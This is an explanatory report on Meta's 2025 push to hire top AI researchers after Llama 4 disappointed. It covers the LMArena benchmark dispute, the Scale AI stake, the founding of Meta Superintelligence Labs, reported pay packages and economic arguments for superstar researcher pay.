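# Meta's 2025 Superintelligence Hiring Spree and the Contest for AI Researchers

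## Llama 4 and the founding of Meta Superintelligence Labs

In mid-2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began trying to hire leading artificial intelligence researchers from its competitors, offering pay on a scale new to the industry. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed in April. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, responded by creating a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), and filling its senior positions mostly with outsiders. Zuckerberg defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. Meta's competitors, especially OpenAI, tried to keep their researchers with money, contract terms and appeals to their missions.

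The episode also bears on how AI developers respond to falling behind competitors. They can slow down, leave the field to others, or spend more to catch up. Which of these they tend to choose matters to anyone who hopes that AI companies might one day agree to move more slowly, because it is hard to make such an agreement with a company that responds to every setback by spending more.

### The labs and their researchers

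Three companies led AI development in the spring of 2025: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes Claude. All three were frontier labs, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba were close enough to compete on some tasks. Meta had the money and chips of a frontier lab, but it was a trailing lab because its best released model was clearly weaker than the leaders' best.

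All of these companies build large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. Researchers tend to specialise in one stage of the work. In the first stage, pre-training, the network learns from an enormous body of text and images, and researchers decide what data to include and how to design the network. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement of the models, describes these choices in some detail. Meta trained on more than 30 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), over twice as many as it used for Llama 3. Its researchers also developed a way to choose settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far each training step changes the network, and found that good settings carried over between models of different sizes. Testing settings on smaller models saves a great deal of money, because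 no lab can afford to repeat a full-size training run until the settings are right.

Post-training turns the raw network into a usable assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good example answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. Meta's researchers found that too much imitation left the model less room to explore during reinforcement learning, so they used Llama models to identify easy examples and cut more than half of the fine-tuning data, or 95% for the largest Llama 4 model. Findings like these take months of failed runs to reach but are short enough to state in a sentence, so someone who has watched a recipe succeed at one lab can bring that knowledge to the next without copying any code. Other specialists work on inference, which means running a finished model quickly and cheaply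 for users.

Labs need computing power, or compute, to train and run their models. Meta used 32,000 specialised chips to pre-train its largest Llama 4 model. Researchers with more compute can test more ideas, so labs compete for staff with chips as well as salaries. Much of the pay comes as shares that vest, meaning they become the employee's own on a schedule, usually over several years. When a rival tries to hire someone, the current employer may make a counteroffer with better terms for staying.

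### Scout, Maverick and Behemoth

Meta's position among the labs rested on giving its models away. It launched the first LLaMA in February 2023 and, according to TechTarget, has offered the models under a permissive licence since Llama 2 that July. Llama models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the network's parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and run or modify the model on their own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their leading models on their own servers and charged for access. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could afford to give its models away, and an open model gives its maker influence if it is good enough that developers want to build on it.

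On 5 April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth. Scout and Maverick both use a "mixture of experts", a design that splits parts of the network into sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. In Maverick each token passes through one shared expert and one of 128 others, so only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters are active for that token. All 400 billion must be held in memory, but processing a token takes about as much computation as it would in a far smaller model. Scout also has 17 billion active parameters, with 16 experts and 109 billion parameters in total, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), which collects figures from the public technical record. Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters and nearly two trillion in total, was still in training. Meta had used it as a "teacher" for Maverick,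 which learned partly from its outputs.

Meta claimed that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash across a broad range of tests, and that Behemoth outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several tests in science and mathematics. These comparisons favoured Meta because they left out the reasoning models that OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had already released. Reasoning models work through a problem in a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, which makes them much stronger at mathematics and code. An early version of Behemoth performed worse than three of them, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Meta still had no reasoning model at the start of July, as Fortune (2025) noted.

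In independent tests, the released models performed respectably but not exceptionally. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported results from Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into one index. Maverick scored 49, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but below GPT-4o at 50 and DeepSeek's V3 at 53. Scout scored 36. A few days later, the firm began accepting a wider range of answer formats and raised Scout to 43 and Maverick to 50, which suggests that gaps of a few points mean little. Maverick was also cheap to run, at up to a tenth of GPT-4o's price.

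The Llama 4 models failed on long documents. Meta had advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens, the equivalent of a shelf of books. Fiction.live, a fiction site, tests whether a model can follow a long, layered story, including what has changed over time and what a given character knows that the reader does not. At 120,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% of the questions correctly, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Maverick did no better than Llama 3.3, its much smaller predecessor. One benchmark is weak evidence, but this one tested Scout's headline feature at roughly a hundredth of the advertised length.

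Later measurements support this assessment. Epoch AI, a research group, merges many benchmarks into a single scale. Its results page *Llama 4 Maverick* lists the model at 132, compared with 128 for the open-weight model Meta had released in July 2024 and 134 for a model OpenAI released on 14 April 2025. Maverick matched the OpenAI model on graduate-level science questions (67% to 66%) but solved half as many problems on a test of code editing (16% to 32%). It ranked 15th of the 101 models Epoch AI was tracking at the time. That was a decent result for a free model but a poor one for a company that had promised the world's leading open models. Part of the damage came from how Meta had presented its scores.

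### The LMArena dispute

LMArena runs a public ranking called Chatbot Arena, in which visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with a statistical model similar to the one used for chess ratings. A model that leads another by D points should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their contests, or about 64% for a 100-point lead. Meta announced a score of 1417 for Maverick, which put it in second place.

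The score belonged to a different version of Maverick from the one Meta released. Meta had disclosed this in a phrase that credited the result to "an experimental chat version". Users who downloaded the released model found it noticeably different from the one on the ranking. On 8 April LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and a statement, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025). LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Its answers in the published contests were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. When LMArena applied its correction for style, which tries to discount length and formatting, the experimental model fell from second place to fifth. LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April.

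Some of Meta's critics called this cheating, as did the headline of Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The article is more careful. LMArena had no rule against customised versions, and Meta had labelled the entry as experimental, but it had not warned that the score did not describe the model people could download. The fall to 32nd also looks worse than it was. Scores in that part of the table were close together, and The Decoder pointed out that older models such as Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although few users would have preferred them. Meta was also accused, more seriously, of training on the benchmark questions themselves. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied this and attributed the uneven quality users were seeing to hosting services that had not yet set the models up properly. The published contests provided no evidence for that accusation, but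 they bear only on the custom version.

The argument widened at the end of the month, when *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a paper later presented at the NeurIPS conference, reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena in a single month before the release. The paper explains that testing many variants can inflate a company's rank, because each score depends partly on which visitors happened to vote. If a company enters 27 equally good variants and each score has a random error with standard deviation σ, the highest score will be, on average, about 2σ above that variant's true strength, so publishing only that score raises the company's rank without any improvement in its model.

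LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed how much testing many variants raises a model's score. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which corresponds to a win rate of under 52%. This gain shrank towards zero as new votes arrived. It objected that a much larger figure of over 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread. LMArena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the ranking, and LMArena was defending its product.

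LMArena seems to be right about luck, since new votes gradually correct a lucky score. But the variants a company tests are rarely equal. If they differ in style, the winner is the one whose style Arena voters like most, and more votes will not remove that advantage. LMArena thinks this is how the system should work, because it helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues call it overfitting to the Arena. The results for the two versions of Maverick support Singh and colleagues. Meta tuned one version for the voters and released another, and the gap between second place and 32nd is far too large for 11 points of luck to explain. Meta has not disclosed how it used the other variants, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the 1417 score came from selection and how much from tuning.

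A strong release of Behemoth, Meta's flagship model, would have made the quarrel over Maverick look minor. In mid-May, however, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially and that the company had put off its release, first to June and then to the autumn or later. Nusca (2025), summarising the story in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, added that Meta had never publicly committed to a date. Meta had described Behemoth in April as among the world's smartest models, but six weeks later its own staff reportedly doubted that it was enough of an advance to release.

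### Scale AI and the attempted purchases

Zuckerberg began to recruit in person. Fox Business' *Meta's Zuckerberg aiming to dominate AI race with recruiting push* relays a June Bloomberg report that he intended to hire about 50 people for a "superintelligence" group, partly out of frustration with Llama 4. The Decoder's *Zuckerberg forms elite AI team to catch up with competitors* recounts from the same report that he met researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs at his houses in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto, and had desks at Meta's headquarters rearranged so that the new team would sit near him. Goldman (2025), in *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*, called the plan a bold bid for relevance against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

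The largest single payment went to Scale AI, which pays people to label images, write example answers and grade outputs, and supplies the results to AI developers as training data. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, and Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, left to lead the new effort at Meta (O'Brien, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, 13 June 2025). Other Scale employees went with him. The stake carried no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), and it valued Scale at more than $29 billion.

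Meta took just under half of Scale and no formal say in running it, which is a strange purchase if one looks only at the shares. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* gives Scale's previous valuation as $13.8 billion, at which 49% would have cost about $6.8 billion, some $7.5 billion less than Meta paid. Scale may well have grown in value since then, so the difference doesn't measure what Meta paid for Wang and his colleagues, but they very likely account for some of it. The Decoder (2025) cites a CNBC report that Meta chose a 49% stake to avoid the regulatory risk of a full acquisition, at a time when the US Federal Trade Commission was already pursuing the company over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all made earlier deals to bring in a start-up's leaders without acquiring the company.

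Wang was an unusual choice to run a research organisation. He had built a business that served researchers but had not led the training of a frontier model. His customers included Google and OpenAI, so he presumably had a good sense of what kinds of data the leading labs were buying. Those customers now had a reason to look elsewhere, because a direct competitor owned half of their supplier. Axios raised the problem as soon as the deal closed. Meta was paying twice the earlier price for a business that its own investment was likely to damage, which again suggests that it mainly wanted something other than the business.

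Meta had tried to buy at least two other companies outright. One was Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. Another was Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, a month after leaving his post as OpenAI's chief scientist. Investors had valued SSI at $32 billion, but it had no product to sell, so a buyer would be paying almost entirely for Sutskever, his team and their research. Sutskever refused both to sell and to take a job, according to a CNBC report summarised in Entrepreneur's *Meta Poaches the CEO of a $32 Billion AI Startup*.

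Meta then recruited SSI's chief executive, Daniel Gross, and his partner in the venture capital firm NFDG, Nat Friedman, who had formerly run the software platform GitHub. Meta also reportedly invested in NFDG, billions of dollars by Fortune's account. Because NFDG was an early investor in SSI, the arrangement may have given Meta a small indirect interest in the company that had just turned it down.

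SSI (2025) announced on 3 July that Gross had left on 29 June and that Sutskever was now chief executive. Sutskever acknowledged rumours of takeover interest and wrote that SSI was "focused on seeing our work through". In the same message, he assured staff and investors that the company had the compute and the team it needed, both of which Meta could have offered. Hu reported for Reuters that sources had confirmed both the attempted purchase and the approach to Sutskever.

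### The memo of 30 June

OpenAI researchers Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren signed with Meta on Friday 27 June to join the new group, and Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported their hiring for Bloomberg the next day. On Monday 30 June, Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo to staff, which Fortune published in full.

MSL took in all of Meta's work on large models: the teams that built Llama, the product teams, the older research group FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), and a new lab that would develop the next generation of models. Wang became chief AI officer and head of the division, and Friedman would work alongside him, leading products and applied research. Reuters' sources said Gross would lead AI products, but in the memo Zuckerberg gave that job to Friedman and did not mention Gross. He also introduced eleven recruits: seven from OpenAI, two from Google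 DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a start-up that makes voice assistants.

| Previous employer | Recruit | Work that Zuckerberg credited |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trapit Bansal | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought; the o-series models |
| OpenAI | Shuchao Bi | GPT-4o voice mode; o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Huiwen Chang | GPT-4o image generation |
| OpenAI | Ji Lin | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 |
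| OpenAI | Hongyu Ren | GPT-4o, o1-mini, o3-mini, o3, o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Jiahui Yu | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o |
| OpenAI | Shengjia Zhao | ChatGPT, GPT-4, GPT-4.1, o3; synthetic data |
| Google DeepMind | Jack Rae | Pre-training of Gemini; reasoning for Gemini 2.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Pei Sun | Post-training, coding and reasoning for Gemini |
| Anthropic | Joel Pobar | Inference |
| Sesame | Johan Schalkwyk | Technical lead for the voice assistant Maya |

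Eight of the eleven recruits had worked on reasoning, either at Google or at OpenAI, whose o-series are reasoning models. Meta's models lacked this capability. Bi, Yu and several of the others had worked on images or speech, and Jones (2025), in *Meta's new hires offer a peek into superintelligence plans*, remarked on that expertise and on the group's range of skills. The credits should be read with some caution because Meta was promoting its new staff, and four of the eleven are listed as builders or co-creators of the same model, o4-mini. They had built it with others, so it was an open question how much of their success at OpenAI they could repeat without their old colleagues. Pobar was returning to Meta, where he had spent eleven years before joining Anthropic.

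In the memo, Zuckerberg wrote that he was excited about Llama 4.1 and 4.2, which would continue in parallel with the new lab's work, and he did not admit that Llama 4 had gone badly. But he wrote that the new lab would aim to "get to the frontier in the next year or so", conceding that Meta was not there. He argued that Meta could succeed because its business could pay for more compute than smaller labs could afford and its products reached billions of people. He did not mention pay, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already spoken publicly of signing bonuses of up to $100 million.

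The failure of Llama 4 had done Meta little financial harm. On 30 July, in its *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), the company reported quarterly revenue of $47.5 billion, nearly all of it from advertising, and operating income of $20.4 billion. The Scale stake had cost about 70% of that operating income. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told investors that generative AI would not contribute meaningfully to revenue that year or the next, but that the separate AI systems that choose posts and advertisements were already earning good returns. Meta had not lost its customers by falling behind OpenAI, and no lender or shareholder was forcing it to catch up. It could have gone on releasing middling open models for years. Zuckerberg chose to compete at the frontier because he thought superintelligence was in sight, and advertising revenue could pay for the attempt.

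Meta expected capital spending of $66 billion to $72 billion in 2025, with the midpoint about $30 billion above 2024 spending, and was building a data centre cluster called Prometheus that would draw more than a gigawatt of power. Li said infrastructure would be the largest source of cost growth in 2026 and employee pay the second largest, partly because Meta would then be paying its new AI staff for a full year. Zuckerberg said on the call that recruits were coming because Meta could give each researcher more compute, and that the team had to stay small because frontier research needs a group that can keep the whole system in mind.

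He also told investors that Wang would lead the new lab and Friedman would run products, as in the memo. Shengjia Zhao, who had signed with Meta less than five weeks earlier, would set the lab's scientific direction as chief scientist.

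## What Meta offered and why a researcher could be worth it

Meta does not publish what it pays individual researchers, so most of the figures for its 2025 offers come from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. WIRED reported packages of up to $300 million over four years, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) put the first-year total alone at more than $100 million in some cases. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called such statements false and complained that pay packages were being "misrepresented all over the place", according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Some of this disagreement arises because a package's total depends heavily on which of its parts are counted and how they are valued.

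### The parts of a package

Bloomberg's sources said the offers usually combined a base salary, a signing bonus and Meta shares, with the shares making up the largest part. According to TipRanks' summary of the Bloomberg report, much of the money depends on performance targets and years of service, so recruits may not receive all of it if they leave early or the shares do badly.

The parts of a pay package carry different risks. A researcher can count on the salary for as long as the job lasts. The signing bonus comes at or near the start, though employers often reserve the right to reclaim it from someone who leaves within a year or two. Shares arrive as they vest, and their value moves with the market until then. An ordinary fall in the share price only reduces the value of an award, but an award that depends on a performance target can pay nothing if the company or the researcher misses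 it.

Press totals add all of this up at face value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "$200 million" package consists of a $16 million signing bonus, $1 million a year in salary for four years, and $180 million in shares that vest evenly over those four years. A recruit who leaves after eighteen months receives about $85 million, or about $65 million if the share price has fallen by 30%.

The totals also don't subtract what the recruit gave up. Meta's offers included large cash bonuses and payment for shares that recruits forfeited by leaving their old employers, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, another DeepLearning.AI article. Someone who gives up $40 million in unvested OpenAI shares for $100 million at Meta is $60 million better off. But Meta's shares are publicly traded, so a recruit can sell them as soon as they vest. OpenAI and Anthropic were private in 2025,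 so their employees had to wait for the company to arrange a sale.

### Deitke, Pang and Tulloch

Matt Deitke was 24 and had recently co-founded a start-up, Vercept, when Zuckerberg called him in the summer of 2025. Meta offered him about $125 million in stock and cash over four years, according to a New York Times report published in The Star as *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025). Deitke declined, preferring to stay with Vercept. Zuckerberg then arranged a meeting, and Meta afterwards doubled the offer to as much as $250 million. IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta* notes that the Times had two sources close to the discussions. Deitke would receive up to $100 million in the first year, and he consulted peers before accepting, according to Newser's *Bidding Wars for AI's Top Talent Would Make an NBA Star Blush*.

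If the first-year figure is right, the other three years pay $50 million each. Deitke would have 40% of the money after one year, compared with 25% on an even schedule, so he has less reason to stay than the contract's length suggests. Because Meta doubled its offer, its first bid was at most half of what it was prepared to pay. Researchers who refused an opening offer may have been able to get much more.

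Deitke has confirmed the hiring and Zuckerberg's part in it. He announced on 21 July that he had joined the previous week, and Benzinga's *'Zuck Reached Out And We Chatted'* quotes him calling the project "the most exciting bet I've seen in tech history". He specialised in 3D computer vision and embodied AI (systems that perceive and act in a physical or simulated space), and had worked at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Nothing in that record suggests he knew the leading labs' training recipes, so Meta must have been paying for what it thought he would discover.

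Ruoming Pang, a more conventional hire, ran the team that built Apple's AI models, and Meta offered him more than $200 million. The Japan Times, carrying Bloomberg's report, says only that Meta would pay the money over "a several-year period" and that the package was in line with those of its other major hires. Most of it depended on share-price targets and length of service, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million*. Apple did not try to match the offer because it far exceeded the pay of every Apple leader except Tim Cook, the chief executive.

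The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up founded in 2025 by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Tulloch had spent almost twelve years at Meta before moving to OpenAI. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, quoted in Lu (2025), *The Aussie Engineer Who Turned Down Mark Zuckerberg's $1.5 Billion Job Offer*, Zuckerberg first tried to buy Thinking Machines. When Murati refused, he approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees and offered Tulloch a billion-dollar package. With top bonuses and "extraordinary stock performance", it could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. Stone called that description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said the value of any package depended on Meta's share price rising.

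Both accounts could be roughly true. If the billion had consisted entirely of shares valued at the signing-day price and vesting evenly over six years, the share price would have had to rise about 12% a year for the total to reach $1.5 billion. Few people would call that growth extraordinary for a large technology company. The billion therefore probably already included bonuses or awards that Tulloch would receive only if things went well, in which case the offer was worth well under $1 billion on the day it was made.

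Tulloch declined, and none of his colleagues accepted an offer at the time, but he joined Meta later that year. A Thinking Machines spokesperson told the Journal that he had left "for personal reasons", according to Reuters, which could not immediately verify the story. The terms on which he joined Meta are not public. The $1.5 billion is the upper limit of an offer he turned down, not what Meta is known to pay him.

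The offer looks less eccentric given that investors valued Thinking Machines at $12 billion, or about $240 million for each of its 50 or so employees. A co-founder with even 5% of the shares would have held $600 million on paper. Meta could not attract such a person with a salary that would impress an ordinary engineer. It had already failed to buy the whole company and was now trying to hire the co-founder it most wanted.

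| Researcher | Reported maximum | Period | Average per year | Share of Meta's 2025 capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Deitke | $250 million | 4 years | $62.5 million | 0.09% |
| Ruoming Pang | More than $200 million | "Several" years | About $50 million, if four years | 0.07% |
| Andrew Tulloch (first offer, declined) | $1.5 billion | At least 6 years | $250 million | 0.36% |

The last column uses $69 billion, the midpoint of Meta's forecast for 2025.

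These were exceptional cases. Lu writes that contracts worth $100 million a year had become the norm, but the same article quotes Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, saying that the high pay was for "a small number of leadership roles". "Look, the market's hot. It's not that hot," he added. According to Dow Jones' *Mark Zuckerberg’s Secret List of Top AI Talent to Poach* (2025), Zuckerberg was working from a list of names he had spent months compiling, and few people had the skills to be on it. Fortune (2026) describes more typical competition at the top of the market, with cash packages in the high six and seven figures at Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Even those were more than young start-ups could afford to give many employees. Shares would make these packages larger, but Deitke's average year was still worth dozens of times as much as a package of a million or two.

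### The claim of $100 million signing bonuses

On 17 June 2025, Sam Altman of rival OpenAI made the $100 million figure public. He said on his brother's podcast, Uncapped, that Meta had been making "giant offers to a lot of people in our team", with signing bonuses of that amount, but that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted so far, as Quartz's *Sam Altman says Meta is dangling $100 million signing bonuses* reported.

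Bosworth responded the following week at a company meeting, and a recording of it leaked. He said that Altman was "being dishonest", according to *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’* (Shibu, 2025). New recruits also disputed the story. Lucas Beyer, who worked on models that combine images and text, was moving from OpenAI to Meta with two colleagues. He wrote on X that they had not received $100 million for signing.

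These statements conflict less than they appear to. Altman was describing offers, which he said the people he most wanted to keep had refused, while Beyer was describing what three people received, so both could be right. Bosworth does contradict Altman on how many people received such offers and whether the money was a signing bonus. On the second point Altman was probably wrong, or at least loose with his terms. A signing bonus is money for joining, whereas the later reports from Bloomberg and the Times describe totals made up mostly of shares and spread over years. But Meta did offer sums that large, if Deitke could have received $100 million in his first year. Siegler, in *$100M AI Signing Bonuses*, a post on his technology site Spyglass, listed exaggeration and conflation among the possible explanations, and conflation fits the later evidence well.

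Both executives had reasons to slant their accounts. A high figure suited Altman because OpenAI employees who thought $100 million was the going rate would have felt insulted by a $20 million offer from Meta. Bosworth had reason to play the amounts down because he was speaking to thousands of Meta employees who earned far less and might reasonably have asked why. Neither released an offer letter, which would have settled the matter.

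### Compute, small teams and Zuckerberg's attention

Meta also competed on working conditions. It offered the extra compute and small team that Zuckerberg had described to investors, both of which affect how much a researcher can discover.

Every experiment uses chips, and at most labs the researchers queue for them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the relation between labour, compute and progress in a simple formula that he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

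progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work, and chips are of little use without researchers to decide what is worth running. Dividing both sides by labour shows that progress per researcher grows as compute per researcher to the power 0.45. A person who moves to a lab with twice as much compute per researcher should therefore get about 37% more done with the same ability. The exponents are rough guesses, but it is hard to dispute that more compute per researcher helps, and researchers whose reputations depend on results have good reason to care about it.

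A small team also leaves more chips for each researcher. It makes individual contributions easier to identify, which matters to someone who expects to change jobs again. But large training runs need a great deal of routine engineering, and Meta could keep the central group small only because thousands of its other employees ran the data centres and prepared the data.

Access to Zuckerberg was the third attraction. He telephoned candidates, visited some of them at home and occasionally brought homemade soup, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Flattery was no doubt part of the appeal, but Zuckerberg also controls the company's votes, so he could promise chips and deliver them without first having to persuade the finance department, as a middle manager would.

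Meta's offers also had to make up for what candidates disliked about the company. Lu quotes the Journal's finding that OpenAI researchers who turned Meta down thought OpenAI was closer to building artificial general intelligence, preferred a smaller company and did not want their work to serve an advertising business. Meta therefore had to pay more for the same person than a lab that researchers already admired.

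### What one researcher might be worth

The argument for paying so much is that a small gain in efficiency can save a lab more than the researcher's pay. For example, if a lab spends $10 billion a year on computing for training and research, a researcher who finds a way to get the same results with 1% less computing would save it $100 million a year, which is more than Deitke's average pay.

The lab will use the freed chips to train a better model rather than to spend less, so the $100 million is the price of the extra chips that would have had the same effect. That is a fair measure of what the freed chips are worth to a company buying chips as fast as it can, because it has shown that it thinks more compute is worth the price.

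The $10 billion is harder to defend. A lab's best-known expense is the final training run of a new model, and these runs are cheaper than many people suppose. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Then 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million, so a 1 per cent saving is worth $1.4 million. An improvement that helps only with one stage of one run therefore does not justify a star's pay. To be worth $100 million, an improvement has to apply far more widely, as many do, to the thousands of experiments behind each model, to later models, or to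 the cost of running models for users.

Credit and luck reduce the estimate further. One can write the expected yearly value of a hire as

V = B × g × c × p

where B is the budget that the improvement affects, g is the fraction it saves, c is the researcher's share of the credit and p is the chance that it works. With B at $10 billion, g at 1%, c at one tenth and p at one half, V is $5 million. To reach Deitke's $62.5 million under the same assumptions, g must be 12.5%. Each of these inputs is invented, and one could choose others that make the pay look like a bargain or a folly. What the formula does establish is that a hire at this price has to bring large improvements, or several of them, because a single 1% gain with normal teamwork and normal luck will not cover the cost.

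Improvements that large do occur. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms rather than larger training runs. This is the strongest evidence that researchers are worth a great deal, though Kaplan has an interest in saying so, because Anthropic has less money than Google or Meta and would like to be known for its methods. The evidence also concerns a company's researchers as a group, so Meta could use it to decide how much to spend on research overall, but not how much to pay any one person. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent if researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, as Tadepalli's formula assumes.

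That formula gives a second way to price a researcher. Because the exponent is 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, a lab would need about 1.2% more research compute to match the effect of 1% more research labour. For a lab that spends $10 billion a year on research compute, that would cost about $122 million. If the lab has 1,000 equally good researchers, each provides 0.1% of the labour and is worth about $12 million a year. Deitke's average pay would be justified if he did the work of five of them, and Tulloch's maximum if he did the work of twenty.

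The result is somewhat suspect because it implies that ordinary researchers at such a lab are badly underpaid. A company that believed this would hire thousands more at a few million dollars each until the gain disappeared. Labs have not hired on anything like that scale, probably because additional people of average ability soon get in each other's way or repeat each other's experiments. If so, the labour in the formula depends more on the quality of a few people than on the number of employees. That assumption favours Zuckerberg's approach of paying enormous sums to a small group, but Meta had no good way to test it before signing the contracts.

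Valuing a research idea is difficult even for the people who have it. Pre-training at least has a common measure, pre-training loss, which tracks how well a raw model can compress text. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. A team can train two small models, one with the new method and one without, and see how much extra compute the older method needs to reach the same loss. But the answer can change with the size of the training run. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a made-up example in which the mixture-of-experts design cuts compute by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10^25. A lab that judged the idea by the small run would have missed most of its value. Few people can judge well which small results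 will grow, and senior recruits were probably selling that skill.

Pre-training loss also doesn't measure the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Most of the recruits in Zuckerberg's memo had worked on reasoning, which labs develop largely in that later stage. To judge their contributions, Meta had to rely on benchmark results, the word of former colleagues and the fame of the models they had worked on. Several had helped build o4-mini, so Meta risked paying for the same success more than once.

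Methods also leak. If Google learns a trick that makes Meta's training 1% cheaper, Meta keeps the saving but loses its advantage over Google. In 2025, though, Meta was trying to acquire knowledge from other labs, so it had to consider whether to pay for something that might soon be free. DeepSeek had described how it trained R1 in a public paper that January, and a patient company might have waited for more such papers. Meta was paying to have the knowledge some months earlier, along with the details that papers leave out.

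The leading labs evidently think those details are valuable. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, unusual access to its internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Contracts and trade-secret law forbid departing employees from taking documents or code, but they offer much weaker protection against a former employee who remembers which approaches failed.

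A famous recruit may also attract others. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a former head of North American recruiting at DeepMind compared such hires to a football team's star quarterback, because people want to work with the best. She warned that even a talented team needs cohesion and that "it's not great to just have a trophy case of researchers". If one hire persuades three others to each accept $10 million less than they would have otherwise, Meta saves $30 million, apart from any value of the recruit's own research. But a large offer can also raise Meta's costs if existing employees learn of it and ask for raises. Paying 1,000 researchers an extra $500,000 each would cost $500 million a year, twice Deitke's entire package.

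### Superstar pay

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen proposed a theory of why a few people in some professions earn far more than colleagues who are nearly as good. Two conditions produce the pattern. First, customers must regard lesser talent as a poor substitute for greater talent, so that hearing several mediocre singers does not make up for missing an excellent one. Second, serving a larger audience must take the performer little or no extra effort. A concert singer could once fill only one hall a night, but a recording can reach everyone who owns a player. The best singer then takes much of the market, so a small difference in ability becomes a large difference in income.

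An improvement in training meets Rosen's second condition almost perfectly. Once someone has found it, a lab can use it in every later model at no additional research cost, and the lab's computing budget takes the place of the singer's audience. If one researcher can make training 1% more efficient and another 0.9%, the difference between them is worth $1,000 at a university with $1 million of computing and $10 million at a company spending $10 billion. Pay rose because budgets did, even though the researchers were no cleverer, and the company with the largest budget has the most to gain from outbidding everyone else for the better researcher. The effect is stronger for methods that, as Davidson points out, save a larger fraction on larger runs.

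The first condition is more doubtful. A lab can often partly replace one outstanding researcher with several good ones and more chips, and Tadepalli's formula is meant to measure how useful that substitution is. Rosen's customers can also hear who sings better, but a lab bidding for another lab's employee sees a reputation and a list of models the person worked on, and cannot easily separate that person's work from the team's.

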